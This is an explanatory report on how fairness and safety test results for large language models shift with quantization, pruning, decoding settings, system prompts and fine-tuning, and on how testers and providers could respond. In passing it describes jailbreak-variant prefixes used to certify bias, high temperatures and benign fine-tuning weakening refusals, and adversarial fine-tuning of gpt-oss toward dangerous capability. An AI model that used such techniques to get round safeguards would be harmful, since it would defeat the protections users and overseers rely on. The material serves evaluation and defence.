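Many people compress open-weight models to run them on cheaper hardware. One method, quantization, stores each weight at lower precision. Before scaling, a 4-bit weight can take only 16 different values, compared with 256 for an 8-bit weight. The rounding slightly changes the model's output scores, which changes some of its answers.

*Investigating Social Bias Changes in Quantized Large Language Models* (Hua, Lotfi and Chen, 2026) compared ten models with 50 quantized versions on 13 bias datasets. Only 11.4% of the overall bias scores changed significantly, and those were about as likely to improve as to get worse. Individual answers changed much more. With no significant change in the overall score, 13% to 14% of answers flipped between biased and unbiased on two datasets, and 21% flipped on another.

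Very uncertain answers flipped 10% to 20% of the time, and confident ones less than 2% of the time on most datasets. This fits the earlier arithmetic on margins, because a small change in scores can reverse a choice only when the options are nearly tied. With 8-bit weights, about 2% of overall scores changed significantly, compared with 9% to 13% for the 4-bit methods. Larger models were no more stable than small ones.

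A stable overall score can also hide opposite changes for different groups. Across the quantized versions of Qwen 2.5 14B, biased answers became 10.3% less common for questions about short people and 7% more common for questions about men. (The paper also gives a wider range, from −14.1% to +18.6%, and describes it as occurring within one model, but its detailed results show that the two figures come from different models.)

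*How Quantization Shapes Bias in Large Language Models* (Marcuzzi, Ning and colleagues, 2025) found more of a trend. In four models, quantization tended to slightly increase stereotyping and unfairness, as measured from the text the models wrote. On ambiguous questions like those in BBQ-Lite, Llama 3.1 8B's bias score rose from 3.8 to between 6.3 and 7.0 out of 100 with two common 4-bit methods. Qwen 2.5 14B's score fell from 2.2 to 1.6 with one method and rose to 3.0 with the other. Toxicity fell, often sharply, but so did the share of useful answers.

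Differences in how researchers recorded a model's answer may explain part of the disagreement. For multiple-choice questions, Hua and colleagues took the option the model gave the highest probability, while Marcuzzi and colleagues often used the answer it wrote. When Marcuzzi and colleagues ran Tamkin and colleagues' decision questions, quantization changed the gap between groups in the probability of "yes" by less than two points. In a related test, the models had to name the group that should benefit or decline to choose. Stronger quantization made them decline less often and favour some groups more.

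Pruning compresses a model by removing weights, and researchers know even less about its effect on fairness. *Less Is More?* (2025) pruned three models that summarise people's opinions. Removing more weights could make the summaries less fair while their quality held up, and the pruning method mattered more than the sample of text used to choose which weights to remove. Marcuzzi and colleagues cite an earlier study by Kirsten and colleagues in which removing whole structures from a model tended to reduce bias. That study measured stereotypes and decisions, not summaries, so both findings could be right.

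## Why a fairness result obtained before release may not hold afterwards

Decoding settings, system prompts and fine-tuning can all change a measured gap between groups, often in a direction nobody predicted. A deployer can't assume that a fairness certificate for one configuration holds for another. To establish that it does, someone must either show that the gap can't differ much between the two configurations or test the new one.

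### The formal argument

Let c be a configuration and D(c) its true disparity on some kind of prompt, such as the difference between men's and women's selection rates on job applications. Testers see only a sample of answers, so a certificate has to allow for bad luck. It has the form

Pr[D(c) ≤ ε] ≥ 1 − δ

where ε is the certified limit and δ is the largest acceptable chance that an unlucky sample leads to a false certificate.

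Suppose a deployer switches to configuration c′. The certificate gives no information about D(c′) unless someone also knows how much the disparity can change between c and c′. If it can change by at most B, then D(c′) ≤ ε + B, so the certificate is still useful if B is small.

For yes-or-no decisions, the gap between two groups' selection rates can't change by more than the sum of the changes in the two rates. This limit may be too loose to help much. For the first hiring tool described earlier, the gap was originally 7 points, and greedy decoding changed the two rates by 45 and 48 points. The limit therefore allowed a gap of up to 100 points, which is the gap that occurred.

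Temperature has a tighter bound when the answer is a single yes or no and there is no cut-off. In that case, the formula for temperature implies that changing it from T to T′ moves any selection rate by at most 0.224 × |ln(T′/T)|. Lowering the temperature from 1 to 0.9 can therefore move each group's rate by at most 2.4 percentage points and the gap between two groups by at most 4.7. Lowering it from 1 to 0.5 could move the gap by up to 31 points. The bound is useless for greedy decoding because the logarithm is infinite.

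Changes in bias are harder to bound for longer answers. Suppose two configurations give each next token such similar probabilities that their choices could be made to agree 99% of the time. Over 500 tokens, this guarantees complete agreement in only 0.99⁵⁰⁰ of answers, or 0.7%. The real difference in bias may be tiny, but this method can't be used to show that. The temperature bound doesn't apply to fine-tuning, which changes the scores themselves. Researchers at the European Commission's Joint Research Centre doubt that anyone can bound the change from fine-tuning.

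### A real certificate and its conditions

Chaudhary, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Certifying Counterfactual Bias in LLMs*, present a certification method called LLMCert-B. It works as follows:

1. The tester takes two prompts that differ only in the group they mention. For example, both might ask the model to complete a sentence about a profession, once for a man and once for a woman.
2. The software puts the same random prefix in front of both prompts. Some prefixes are strings of 100 random tokens. Others are altered versions of known jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get round a model's safety training.
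3. A program called a bias detector compares the two answers and marks the pair as biased or unbiased.
4. After 50 prefixes, the software uses the number of unbiased pairs to calculate a 95% confidence interval for the probability that a new random prefix would also give an unbiased pair.

The last step uses the Clopper-Pearson method, which is exact for small samples. If all 50 pairs are unbiased, the lower limit for the share of unbiased pairs is 0.025^(1/50), or 92.9%. A perfect score is therefore still consistent with bias in up to about 7% of pairs.

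Sampling many prefixes can reveal problems that a fixed test misses. GPT-4 gave unbiased answers to the profession prompts 99.9% of the time with one well-known jailbreak in its original form. With random variations of that jailbreak, the average interval for this rate was 80% to 96%. The models are old, but the comparison is a good argument for certifying a range of prompts instead of testing a fixed list.

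Each certificate still holds a lot fixed:

| Condition | Value in the main experiments | A change that would need a new certificate |
|---|---|---|
| Weights | One released version of each model | Fine-tuning or a model update |
| Temperature | 1.0 | An employer sets it to zero for consistency |
| Top-k | 10 | The software uses another cut-off |
| Prompts | One set of prompts and one way of generating prefixes | The product handles a different task |
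| Filters | Off for Gemini | The product turns them on |
| Bias detector | One program for each dataset | The deployer cares about another kind of bias |

The detector for the profession prompts matched human judgement in 76% of cases but caught only half of the pairs that people considered biased. Chaudhary and colleagues accept that a perfect detector would probably have given worse results. Their certificates bound how often the detector finds bias, not how often bias occurs.

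In *Sound Probabilistic Safety Bounds for Large Language Models*, Nazeri, Schmuck and colleagues (2026) applied the same statistical method to harmful answers. They sampled one model's answers to one prompt at two temperatures. They found no harmful answers at 0.7 and four at 1.0, so the confidence intervals differed.

They also offer a method that doesn't depend on luck in sampling. It searches the tree of possible answers for harmful ones and adds up their probabilities. The total is a guaranteed minimum for the chance of harm, because any harmful answers the search missed could only add to it. The method can prove that a model is at least somewhat dangerous but never that it is safe. Like the bounds in *BEAVER*, the total applies to only one configuration.

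In the usual black-box audit, as *Robust Decentralized Fairness Auditing* (2026) describes it, an outside auditor can't inspect the model and estimates the gap between groups only from its answers to queries. The result therefore applies to whatever configuration the company was running at the time. *Audit Me If You Can* (2026) presents a method that needs fewer queries, but warns that even a tight bound on a disparity does not guarantee a fair system, because the chosen measure may miss the most serious harms.

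### The cost of testing many configurations

Without a useful bound, testers can still test every configuration they care about. Hoeffding's inequality gives a safe estimate of how many answers they need. If a group's true selection rate is p, and its rate in n independent answers is p̂, then

Pr(|p̂ − p| ≥ t) ≤ 2 exp(−2nt²)

Setting the right-hand side equal to δ gives n = ln(2/δ) / (2t²). To estimate one group's rate to within 0.05 with 95% confidence, a tester needs 738 answers.

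If the tester simply repeated this for 100 settings, each estimate could have a 5% chance of missing by more than the margin, so as many as five might be wrong on average. The standard correction is to divide δ by 100, which keeps the chance of even one error below 5%. Each setting then needs 1,659 answers, or about 166,000 per group in total. (Guaranteeing the rates of two groups at once raises 1,659 to 1,798, and the gap between them could still be off by 0.10.)

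A company can feasibly collect this many yes-or-no answers. Covering 100 settings takes only 2.25 times as many answers per setting as testing one, because the required number grows logarithmically with the number of settings. Greater precision requires a much larger increase, since reducing the margin from 0.05 to 0.01 multiplies the number of answers by 25.

For single-token decisions without a cut-off, a tester can also cover the temperatures between the tested ones. Testing 23 temperatures, each 10% lower than the last, covers the range from 2 down to about 0.2. At any temperature in that range, each group's true rate is within 1.2 percentage points of its true rate at the nearest tested temperature. Greedy decoding needs a separate test. With a top-p or min-p cut-off, the rates can change abruptly between tested temperatures, so even closely spaced tests may miss a change.

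Fine-tuning is different because it can produce too many versions of a model to list. Fraser and colleagues' cleaned training sets had 14,624 examples each. The number of ways to choose 1,600 examples from one of these sets has more than 2,000 digits, and changing the random seed or collecting new data would add more versions.

A provider can't test every possible fine-tuned version of its model, but it could test a random sample, as LLMCert-B does with prompts. If it trained 59 randomly chosen versions and all of them were fair, it could be 95% confident that at least 95% of versions chosen in the same way would be fair. This is quite feasible with small LoRA runs. But the provider would have to guess what data its customers will use, and a customer with unusual data could learn very little from the result.

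*The Impossibility of Fair LLMs* (Anthis, Lum and colleagues, 2024) cites a proof by Lechner and colleagues that no nontrivial model can be fair on every population someone might apply it to. The paper concludes that no general-purpose model can be fair in general, though it still recommends testing for specific uses. It also reports that critics of the EU AI Act and SB 1047, a California safety bill, complain that developers can't guarantee the behaviour of models that other people can substantially modify.

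### D-hacking

A fairness result may fail to hold because of chance, but also because of how people choose what to test and which results to report. Black, Gillis and Hall (2024), in *D-Hacking*, use the term discrimination-hacking, or d-hacking, for choosing a model because it looks fair under particular test conditions when the result doesn't generalise. They compare it to p-hacking, in which a researcher tries different analyses until one gives a statistically significant result. A developer can d-hack deliberately or by honestly picking the best-looking result.

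The researchers trained four standard types of classifier on Boston mortgage data to treat men and women equally. They split the data at random into training and test sets ten times. Logistic regression was the least fair on average, with a gap of about 20 percentage points between men's and women's approval rates, compared with 9 to 11 for the others. But on one split its gap was only 6.7 points, the smallest of the four. A developer who saw only that split and wanted the fairest model would have chosen the type that was least fair on average.

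Choosing a convenient population has a similar effect. Black and colleagues trained and tested the same types of model in the county that contains Boston, then tested them in a more rural area nearby. The gap for logistic regression rose from 8.7 to 30.6 points, and the model that had looked fairest in the Boston area was no longer the fairest in the rural one.

Generative AI gives a tester many more choices in how to run a test. If a hiring tool passes the four-fifths rule at one temperature and fails at another, its vendor can report only the passing result. The vendor can also repeat the test with a fixed configuration and report the smallest gap. Suppose the true gap is 8 percentage points and each test uses 500 applications per group, with selection rates near 50%. The smallest gap in ten tests will be about 3 points on average. A tester can also choose which model writes the red-team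 prompts. In an experiment by Zollo and colleagues, this choice alone was enough to make the worst chatbot look like the fairest.

The correction for testing 100 settings also protects against some d-hacking. It gives 95% confidence that all 100 estimates are accurate at once, so that confidence also applies to whichever one a vendor chooses to advertise. This works only if the vendor counts every test it ran. For that reason, Black and colleagues suggest that companies record all their analyses and register their testing plans in advance. They also suggest that regulators run tests on data that companies haven't seen.

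### Combining fair models

A deployer can also change a system by adding another model, such as a filter or a second screening step. Fairness results for the separate models don't show whether the combination is fair.

Suppose an employer uses one model to check qualifications and another to rate cover letters, and interviews only applicants who pass both. Each model passes half of the men and half of the women. If both models pass the same men but opposite halves of the women, half of the men get interviews and none of the women do. In a less extreme case, each model has a selection-rate ratio of 0.85 and the two decisions are independent. The ratio for the whole process is then 0.72, which fails the four-fifths rule.

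Dwork and Ilvento (2018), in *Fairness Under Composition*, prove a related result for fairness between individuals. Their definition requires that two people who are similar for a particular task have similar chances of a good outcome. They consider two advertisers, one offering jobs and the other selling household goods, competing for a single space on a web page.

For example, a job advertiser and a household goods advertiser might compete to show adverts to two people who are equally qualified for the job. The job advertiser bids for each person half of the time, which is fair. The household goods advertiser bids for the first person 60% of the time and for the second 20% of the time, because the first is more interested in household goods. This is also fair for advertising household goods. If the household goods advertiser wins whenever both bid, the first person sees the job advert 0.4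 × 0.5 = 20% of the time and the second sees it 0.8 × 0.5 = 40% of the time.

Dwork and Ilvento show that for any two tasks on which people can differ, there are classifiers that are fair separately but unfair when the tasks compete, under any tie-breaking rule. Some combinations are still fair. In this example, the website could toss a coin to choose an advertiser and then consider only that advertiser's bid. Both people would then see the job advert 25% of the time. Components that look unfair can also form a fair system, so testing the components separately can't reliably show whether the whole system is fair or unfair.

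Anthis and colleagues apply this to language models, which often pass their output to other models. For example, ChatGPT has written prompts for the image generator DALL-E. They also suggest that a capable model might one day check another model's output and correct it to suit the context. But the checking model might have blind spots of its own, so a deployer would still have to test the whole system.

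### Objections

If most users keep the default settings, a provider worried about its total effect on society has good reason to test those settings first. For example, if 95% of decisions use the default configuration with a gap of 3 points, the overall gap can't exceed 8 points however the model behaves in the other 5%, provided both groups encounter the changed configuration equally often. But other employers' use of the default doesn't help a woman rejected by an employer whose settings exclude women. Some parts of a configuration also have no meaningful default. A firm that builds a hiring tool has to write its own system prompt, and fine-tuning by definition changes the released model.

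A certificate for the default settings is still useful despite the formal argument. It can expose a model that is biased as released, give buyers a common basis for comparison, and provide a starting point for measuring later changes. These are good reasons to keep issuing certificates, but "fair at temperature 1, on these prompts" should not be shortened to "fair". Buyers should also be careful when comparing models, because the order may change with the settings, as it did for Saito and colleagues' diffusion models.

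There is also some evidence that small changes have small effects. Chaudhary and colleagues varied the temperature and top-k for Mistral 7B on 100 sets of prompts and saw only minor changes in the average bounds. They suggest that combining many samples smooths out decoding noise and reveals the model's own bias. If this holds more widely, one certificate could cover a useful range of settings.

However, this study tested one older model, and an average over 100 sets of prompts can hide changes in opposite directions. Other studies found large effects from the same kind of change. For example, CodeLlama's bias score more than doubled at a lower temperature. Which changes will have small effects is also hard to predict. Fine-tuning on 1,600 harmless examples is a modest change by most standards, but it often weakened refusals in Cao and colleagues' experiments. This is a good reason not to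 use the amount of training to judge how fine-tuning affects fairness either.

The last objection is that the limits of a vendor's fairness certificate may seem unimportant, because liability for discrimination depends on what happens to people. Under the US doctrine of disparate impact, a policy that looks neutral can be illegal if it disadvantages a protected group without sufficient justification. Even a justified policy can be illegal if a less discriminatory alternative would serve the same purpose. An employer whose tool rejects too many women can't escape liability by showing the certificate, so it has a reason to test its own configuration.

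Legal liability gives deployers an incentive, but it works after people have been harmed, and claims are hard to prove. US courts have generally required plaintiffs to show that a disparity is large, statistically significant and caused by the policy they are challenging. If an employer interviews 20 of 50 men and 14 of 50 women, the women's interview rate is 0.70 times the men's, well below four-fifths, but a fair process would produce a gap at least this large by chance about one time in five. Hundreds of small employers could use the same tool without any one of them producing convincing evidence. Sexualised pictures and insulting descriptions are mostly outside the scope of such claims because they don't allocate jobs or loans.

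It is also unclear who is responsible when one company builds a model and another changes it. Zollo and colleagues note that US civil rights law has traditionally focused on the deployer, though recent cases suggest that developers may be liable too. A deployer may have relied on the developer's test when it chose the model. Black and colleagues argue that since courts make plaintiffs prove that a disparity is more than an accident of measurement, companies that claim their models are fair should have to meet a comparable standard.

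## Testing the settings and versions people will use

Testers can't cover every configuration that people will use, but with a modest test they can cover the likely settings and tell buyers which ones they tested.

### A test protocol

A workable protocol has five steps:

1. List every setting that users can reach, including decoding settings, system prompts, reasoning effort and the model versions on offer.
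2. Choose a few values for each setting, including the default and both extremes, and test every combination. These combinations form a grid.
3. Collect several outputs for each prompt at each point on the grid. The number depends on how rare a failure the tester wants to catch, as the refusal experiments showed.
4. Report the worst result beside the result for the default settings, with a margin of error for each.
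5. Publish the range of settings, prompts and users for which the tester claims the result.

Some controls do nothing, so testers should check each one before relying on it. Of the 205 models catalogued in *A minimal probe of task modeling in language models* (2026), 33 offer no temperature control. Most of these reject the setting, but a few accept it and then ignore it. A tester who set the temperature to 0 and then 1 on one of those few models would test the same configuration twice and conclude that temperature makes no difference.

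Services that pass requests on to a model can also hide which settings the model used. *The psychophysics of affect in large language models* (2026) requested a temperature of 0.5 from every model, but Kimi K2.5's documentation lists its temperature as fixed, and the service that passed on the requests didn't report which value applied.

Each added setting multiplies the number of configurations to test. Three temperatures and two system prompts make six, and adding three values of top-p and two levels of reasoning effort makes 36. A tester can save money by running a small set of cases on all 36 and then testing only the default and the worst few in full. The full test needs new cases, because the configuration that looks worst out of 36 may have scored badly partly by chance. Evaluators who tune a test face the same problem, and *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), from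 the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, advises them to keep separate data for the final result.

### A worked example

Suppose a vendor sells a tool that reads a CV and recommends for or against an interview. (The numbers in this example are invented.) Employers can set the temperature to 0, 0.5 (the default) or 1. They can also choose between a standard system prompt and a selective one for jobs with many applicants, which tells the model to recommend only outstanding candidates.

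The vendor takes 400 CVs for the kinds of job the tool is meant for and makes two versions of each, one with a man's name and one with a woman's. It collects five answers to each version at temperatures 0.5 and 1, and one answer at temperature 0, because repeats there would be nearly identical. That makes 17,600 answers.

| System prompt | Temperature | Men recommended | Women recommended | Ratio |
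|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 0 | 44% | 36% | 0.82 |
| Standard | 0.5 (default) | 43% | 37% | 0.86 |
| Standard | 1 | 42% | 38% | 0.90 |
| Selective | 0 | 18% | 13% | 0.72 |
| Selective | 0.5 | 19% | 15% | 0.79 |
| Selective | 1 | 21% | 17% | 0.81 |

The default passes the four-fifths rule, but the selective prompt fails it at two of the three temperatures. Which configuration is worst depends on the measure, so the vendor has to choose its measure before it sees these results. The selective prompt at temperature 0 has the worst ratio, while the standard prompt at temperature 0 has the largest gap in percentage points, at 8 points instead of 5.

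The vendor should also check whether the worst result could be due to chance. With the selective prompt at temperature 0, the tool recommended 72 of the 400 CVs under a man's name and 52 under a woman's. Suppose it recommended 44 CVs under both names, 28 only under the man's and 8 only under the woman's. If the name made no difference, a split at least as uneven as 28 to 8 would occur less than once in 800 tests. Even after allowing for the six configurations tested, the bias is very probably real. Its size is less certain, because the 95% confidence interval for the ratio of women's to men's recommendations runs from about 0.60 to 0.88. Halving the width of that interval would take roughly four times as many CVs.

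The vendor can now publish measured ratios of 0.82 to 0.90 for the standard prompt at three temperatures, on CVs like the ones it tested. To promise "at least 0.8", it would need to test more CVs, since 0.82 is only just above that. It also shouldn't claim that the tool passes at every temperature from 0 to 1, because a tool can pass at two temperatures and fail between them, as an earlier example showed. For the selective prompt, the vendor should publish the failure and either rewrite the prompt or withdraw it. If an employer writes a third prompt, the published results don't cover it and it needs a new test.

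Some tools write summaries for a recruiter without making a recommendation, so the vendor has no selection rate to measure. In a résumé experiment, Zollo and colleagues compared summaries of the same résumé under different names for tone, length, and words suggesting emotional intelligence or reliability. The models with larger gaps on these measures also produced larger gaps in the simulated interview decisions. The experiment covered only five models, so this is suggestive at best, but a vendor could add such measures to each point on a grid with little extra work.

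### Flags, safe ranges and warnings

Most users will never run a grid. Zollo and colleagues suggest three kinds of help for them and for testers:

- a tool that finds risky settings automatically, so that testers can examine them more closely;
- ranges of settings that developers have found safe for all demographic groups and recommend to users;
- a monitor that warns users about possible fairness problems as they change the settings.

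In the image experiment, for example, the tool would have flagged guidance scales of about 7 and above, where the gap between groups was large. The developer could then recommend a lower range, and the product could show a warning when a user set the scale above that range.

Zollo and colleagues describe these as directions for research. They built none of them and say the ideas still need to be tested.

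Flagging looks feasible for tools that answer with a single token, because the vendor can calculate the selection rates at every temperature from one set of recorded scores. This method doesn't work for longer answers.

Safe ranges are harder to set because a range that suits one model may not suit another, as the code study showed. Developers would need to find a new range for each model and probably for each task. Warnings appear only in products that include them, so someone who runs an open-weight model with their own software will never see one.

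### Fairness cards

Even a thorough test is hard to use if nobody knows how the tester ran it. Vladimirova, Franceschi and Issenhuth (2026), in *Fairness Failure in Generative Models is an Evaluation Problem*, propose that every fairness test come with a fairness card, a short document that lists the choices behind the result. They published a completed card for their own test of Qwen2.5-7B, a small open-weight model. Its main entries include:

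| Entry | What the Qwen card lists | Why it matters |
|---|---|---|
| Checkpoint | The exact version, at 16-bit precision | Fine-tuned and compressed versions may behave differently |
| Deployment surface | The model alone, with a one-line system prompt and no filters | A product may add its own instructions and filters |
| Prompts | Four kinds of writing task, each worded five ways | A small change of wording can change the result |
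| Decoding | Temperature 0.2 with top-p 0.9, and 0.7 with top-p 0.95, with five seeds each | Both the settings and chance affect the output |
| Refusals | Counted and scored | Leaving them out can hide a group that the model refuses more often |
| Scoring | Word lists fixed in advance | Another scoring method might give another verdict |

The Qwen test results depended heavily on what the model was asked to write. The researchers generated 3,200 texts about Christian men, Christian women, Muslim men and Muslim women, and counted how many contained words from a list of stereotypes, such as "submissive" or "fanatical". They flagged any result above 5%, a threshold chosen for illustration. The figure for the worst-affected group was 23% when the model continued a story and 4% when it wrote a memo for a human resources department. The same model would therefore have failed a test that used only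 stories but passed one that used only memos. A word list is a crude measure, though, and stories may contain words like "aggressive" for innocent reasons. Changing only the random seed moved the worst group's figure between 9.4% and 12.5%.

Vladimirova and colleagues also tested a model that Mistral serves to customers. They asked it which of two people, Philippe or Elena, was the senior manager, and added an irrelevant sentence about their hobbies. With one such sentence and low randomness, the model chose Elena in 50% of answers and Philippe in 26%. With more randomness, it chose Elena in 26% and Philippe in 28%. Each set had only 50 answers, so Philippe led by a single answer, which is weak support for the researchers' claim that the verdict flipped. The fact that Elena lost her lead is better evidence that the randomness setting mattered.

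A vendor could fill in a card honestly after testing at only one temperature, so a card doesn't ensure broad testing. It does let a buyer who plans to use another temperature see that the test didn't cover it.

### What testers report now

Few public test results include even the basic settings. *Evaluation Cards* (Reuel, Chim and colleagues, 2026) examined 50,461 combinations of a model, a benchmark and a measure in public records. The temperature was missing from 93.9% of them, and the maximum answer length, which can also affect scores, was missing from 95.6%.

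For 180 pairs of model and benchmark, both the developer and an independent tester had reported results. The developers' records for these pairs contained none of the basic settings, while the independent testers' records contained 16.6% of them on average. Developers may have published some of the missing settings elsewhere without anyone copying them into the record, but a buyer who consults the record still can't tell which configuration produced the score.

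The missing settings make disagreements between scores hard to resolve. Where Reuel and colleagues could compare different organisations' scores for the same model and measure, 52% of the comparisons differed by more than their 5% threshold. Different settings could explain some of those differences, but so could chance, which the threshold doesn't account for. Repeating the tests would help separate the two. Few benchmark studies measure this uncertainty, partly because repeated runs take time and money, as Blackwell, Barry and Cohn (2024) note in *Towards Reproducible LLM Evaluation*.

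### Official guidance

Government bodies have begun to recommend that evaluators report how they ran their tests. In its July 2026 guidance, the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science tells evaluators to document and justify their choices of temperature, top-p and top-k, and to report reasoning effort alongside the results. It also tells them to run each test item several times and to record the model version, the settings and whether the model's safeguards were on. They should also record which company served the model, since companies may serve the same model at different levels of numerical precision.

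The guidance mostly covers capability tests, such as how well a model answers science questions. The network excluded refusal tests, red teaming and tests of how a model tends to behave, which include much fairness testing. Capability testers often look for the settings that produce a model's best performance, while safety and fairness testers need to find those that produce its worst behaviour. The advice on record-keeping suits both kinds of testing, but the settings should be chosen separately for each.

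The network built on work by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), which published a draft of *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* for comment in January 2026. The draft is voluntary guidance for deployers as well as developers and outside testers. A deployer with an unusual product may get more from NIST's *The TEVV-Athlon Framework for Evaluating AI Systems* (2026), a draft method for designing tests around an organisation's own goals.

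A formal documentation standard might omit much of the configuration. NIST's *Proposed Zero Draft for a Standard on Documentation of AI datasets* (2025) would cover datasets and models but not whole systems. System prompts and filters are part of the system, so a company could follow such a standard without describing either.

### Fine-tuned versions of open-weight models

Providers of open-weight models can fine-tune and test some versions themselves before release. Raman and colleagues want providers to study which biases survive fine-tuning, and to test safeguards by deliberately trying to defeat them. They cite a test of this kind that Wallace and colleagues ran at OpenAI before the company released its gpt-oss models in August 2025. Wallace's team fine-tuned gpt-oss to be as capable as possible in two dangerous fields, biology and cybersecurity. These versions still did worse than o3,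 a closed OpenAI model, and were at most slightly better than other open-weight models in biology. The results contributed to OpenAI's decision to release the weights.

Such a test estimates how much harm a skilled attacker could do with current techniques. Attackers may later find better techniques or better data, and a provider can't recall weights that people have already downloaded. The test also provides little evidence about ordinary users. For example, a shop can't use it to predict whether training on its customer-service records will weaken the model's refusals or widen a gap between groups.

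A test for ordinary users could follow Cao and colleagues' experiment, which fine-tuned each model 15 times, using five harmless datasets with three random seeds each. The provider could run its usual refusal and fairness tests on all 15 versions and publish the worst result beside the original model's. Testing only one version would be unreliable because the effect on refusals varied widely with the dataset and the seed.

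### Dividing the work

Neither providers nor deployers can do all the testing well, because providers know the model and deployers know how it will be used. Raman and colleagues therefore propose splitting the work. Providers would study how their development decisions affect fairness later, and disclose which companies use their models and for what. Without that information, it is hard to tell whether the original model, the deployer's changes or misuse made a product biased, and each company can blame the other. A provider that can't afford the research would disclose more so that outsiders could do it.

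Deployers would disclose which social groups their users belong to, how the product adapts to each user, what people use it for, and whether anyone has modified the model. They could share the sensitive details only with auditors or regulators. They would also test the product before and after launch, using real and artificial data, with outside testers and their own staff.

Tests before launch miss some problems because they depend on guesses about how people will use the product. Complaints after launch reveal problems that users notice, but a rejected applicant rarely knows how the tool treated anyone else. A deployer can find bias against a group only by comparing groups in its own records.

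The proposal does not explicitly cover decoding settings, although a deployer's choice of temperature can matter as much as modifying the model. The simplest remedy would be to attach a fairness card at each stage. The provider would record the range of settings it tested, and the deployer would record the configuration it uses.

### When to test again

Vladimirova and colleagues recommend repeating the same fairness test after release and publishing any differences. A fixed schedule would catch slow changes, but some events should trigger a new test straight away:

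| Change | Example | What to test again |
|---|---|---|
| New weights | The provider updates the model, or the deployer fine-tunes or compresses it | The whole grid |
| New system prompt | An employer adds an instruction to be fair | The new prompt at every temperature in use |
| New settings | An employer chooses a temperature outside the published range | The new setting with every system prompt in use |
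| New users | A tool tested on office jobs starts to screen nurses | The default and the worst known configuration, with new cases |

The last trigger is easy to overlook because nobody has changed the software, but one of Black and colleagues' mortgage models became much less fair when they tried it in a new area.

Deployers may also not notice when a model's weights change. The Mistral model in the test above was called "mistral-small-latest", a name that can refer to a new version after each update. A deployer that wants its test results to remain valid should use a fixed version if the provider offers one. Some laws also require a new assessment after certain changes, but reassessing after those changes makes sense even where no law requires it.

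### Costs and small deployers

Generating the model's answers is often a small part of a test's cost. In the CV example, suppose each request contains 1,500 tokens, at $2 per million. The 17,600 answers would cost about $53. If the model also wrote 2,000 tokens of reasoning per answer, at $10 per million, the total would be about $400. Staff time would cost much more, because someone has to collect suitable CVs, check the scoring and interpret the results. Greater precision also gets expensive quickly, as the earlier formula showed.

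Small deployers may reasonably object that they have no one to do this work. Raman and colleagues share this concern and warn that heavy requirements could favour the largest companies. They would scale the duties to a company's resources and the potential harm. But they don't think a small system should be exempt from scrutiny just because of its size, since even a simple model can do serious damage if it helps decide who gets a loan or an organ transplant. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science does not say which parts of a test an evaluator with little money should do first.

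The vendor can do much of the testing by running the grid once for all its customers. A small employer that stays within the published range then needs only a brief check on its own kind of applicant. It probably has too few applicants to detect a moderate bias alone, but the vendor could combine results from many employers that use the same configuration. An employer that wants its own system prompt or fine-tuned version would have to pay for a new test. If it can't afford one, it can keep the version the vendor has already tested.

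## Restricting what users can change and detecting what has changed

Every setting users can change increases the number of configurations someone has to test. If the provider fixes temperature and top-p, only four of the 36 combinations in the grid described earlier remain. OpenAI and Anthropic have fixed both in their newest models, and Google has in some of its own, but none of the three presents this as a safety measure.

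### How the sampling controls disappeared

OpenAI first stopped users from changing the temperature in its early reasoning models, such as o1 and o3. It did the same with GPT-5 in August 2025, which affected many customers who were used to choosing their own temperature. In the developer forum thread *Temperature in GPT-5 models*, one customer described setting GPT-5 nano's temperature to 0.1 and getting an error because the model supported only the default value of 1.

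OpenAI then partly lifted these restrictions. According to OpenAI's *Using GPT-5.2*, GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2 accept a custom temperature or top-p, and return token probabilities, only when reasoning effort is "none". That was the default for GPT-5.2, so customers who didn't change the reasoning setting still had the old controls. The CV-screening study found that GPT-6 Luna and GPT-6.1 Sol also accepted custom settings with reasoning off. This exception seems to have ended with the next release. OpenAI's *Using GPT-6.2* tells developers to leave out temperature, top-p and requests for token probabilities, and to replace an effort of "none" with "low".

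Anthropic withdrew the controls in two steps. With Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Haiku 4.5 in 2025, it let customers set temperature or top-p but not both. Since Claude Opus 4.7, released in April 2026, it has rejected any request with a non-default temperature, top-p or top-k. The restriction also applies to Claude Fable 5.1, according to Anthropic's *Migrating to Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1*. Anthropic extended it to the small, fast Haiku line in October 2026. According to Anthropic's *Release notes*, code written for Haiku 4.5 can fail on Haiku 5.5 if it sends any of the three settings. Firms use models like Haiku to sort and label large volumes of text, and many of them would choose a low temperature for that work.

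Google's restriction doesn't make requests fail, so it is easier to miss. Vincent Schmalbach reports on his blog, citing Google's migration guide, that requests to Gemini 3.6 Flash and Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite can still include the three settings, but the settings have no effect. The vendor EvoLink quotes Google as saying that future generations of its models will return an error instead. In 2025, DeepSeek's reasoning model also accepted a temperature setting but ignored it.

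Most models in the catalogue mentioned earlier still offer a temperature setting, and anyone who runs an open-weight model on their own hardware can set whatever they like.

### What the companies say about it

Neither OpenAI nor Anthropic gives a reason in its instructions to developers. Anthropic recommends guiding the model with prompts instead, and notes that a temperature of zero never guaranteed identical outputs. OpenAI suggests adjusting reasoning effort, verbosity and maximum length. One participant in *Temperature in GPT-5 models* looked for a justification, found none, and guessed that OpenAI might be adjusting the sampling automatically.

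Watermarking is another possible reason Anthropic fixed the sampling settings. A text watermark is a hidden statistical pattern in a model's choice of words, which software can later detect. Anthropic warns that text from several older models, including Opus 4.6, may not reliably carry its watermark if the customer changed a sampling setting, but it gives no such warning for Opus 4.7 or later models. However, Anthropic doesn't link watermarking to its decision to fix the settings. Fixed settings are convenient for watermarking, but this is weak evidence about why Anthropic fixed them.

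Whatever the motive, the change helps with safety because it stops API customers from using high temperatures to weaken refusals, and a test at the default temperature now applies to all users. A provider concerned only with safety could have been less strict, for example by allowing a tested range of temperatures or by using refusal-gated decoding.

The benefit for fairness is less clear, because the effects of prompts are much harder to predict than those of temperature. For a single yes-or-no answer, a tester can calculate how far a change in temperature could move a selection rate. Nobody has a comparable formula for adding a sentence to a system prompt, and in the mortgage and code studies, even a request to be fair could make results worse. An employer who used to set a low temperature may now write "be consistent and apply strict standards", and that instruction needs its own test.

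### Settings that silently do nothing

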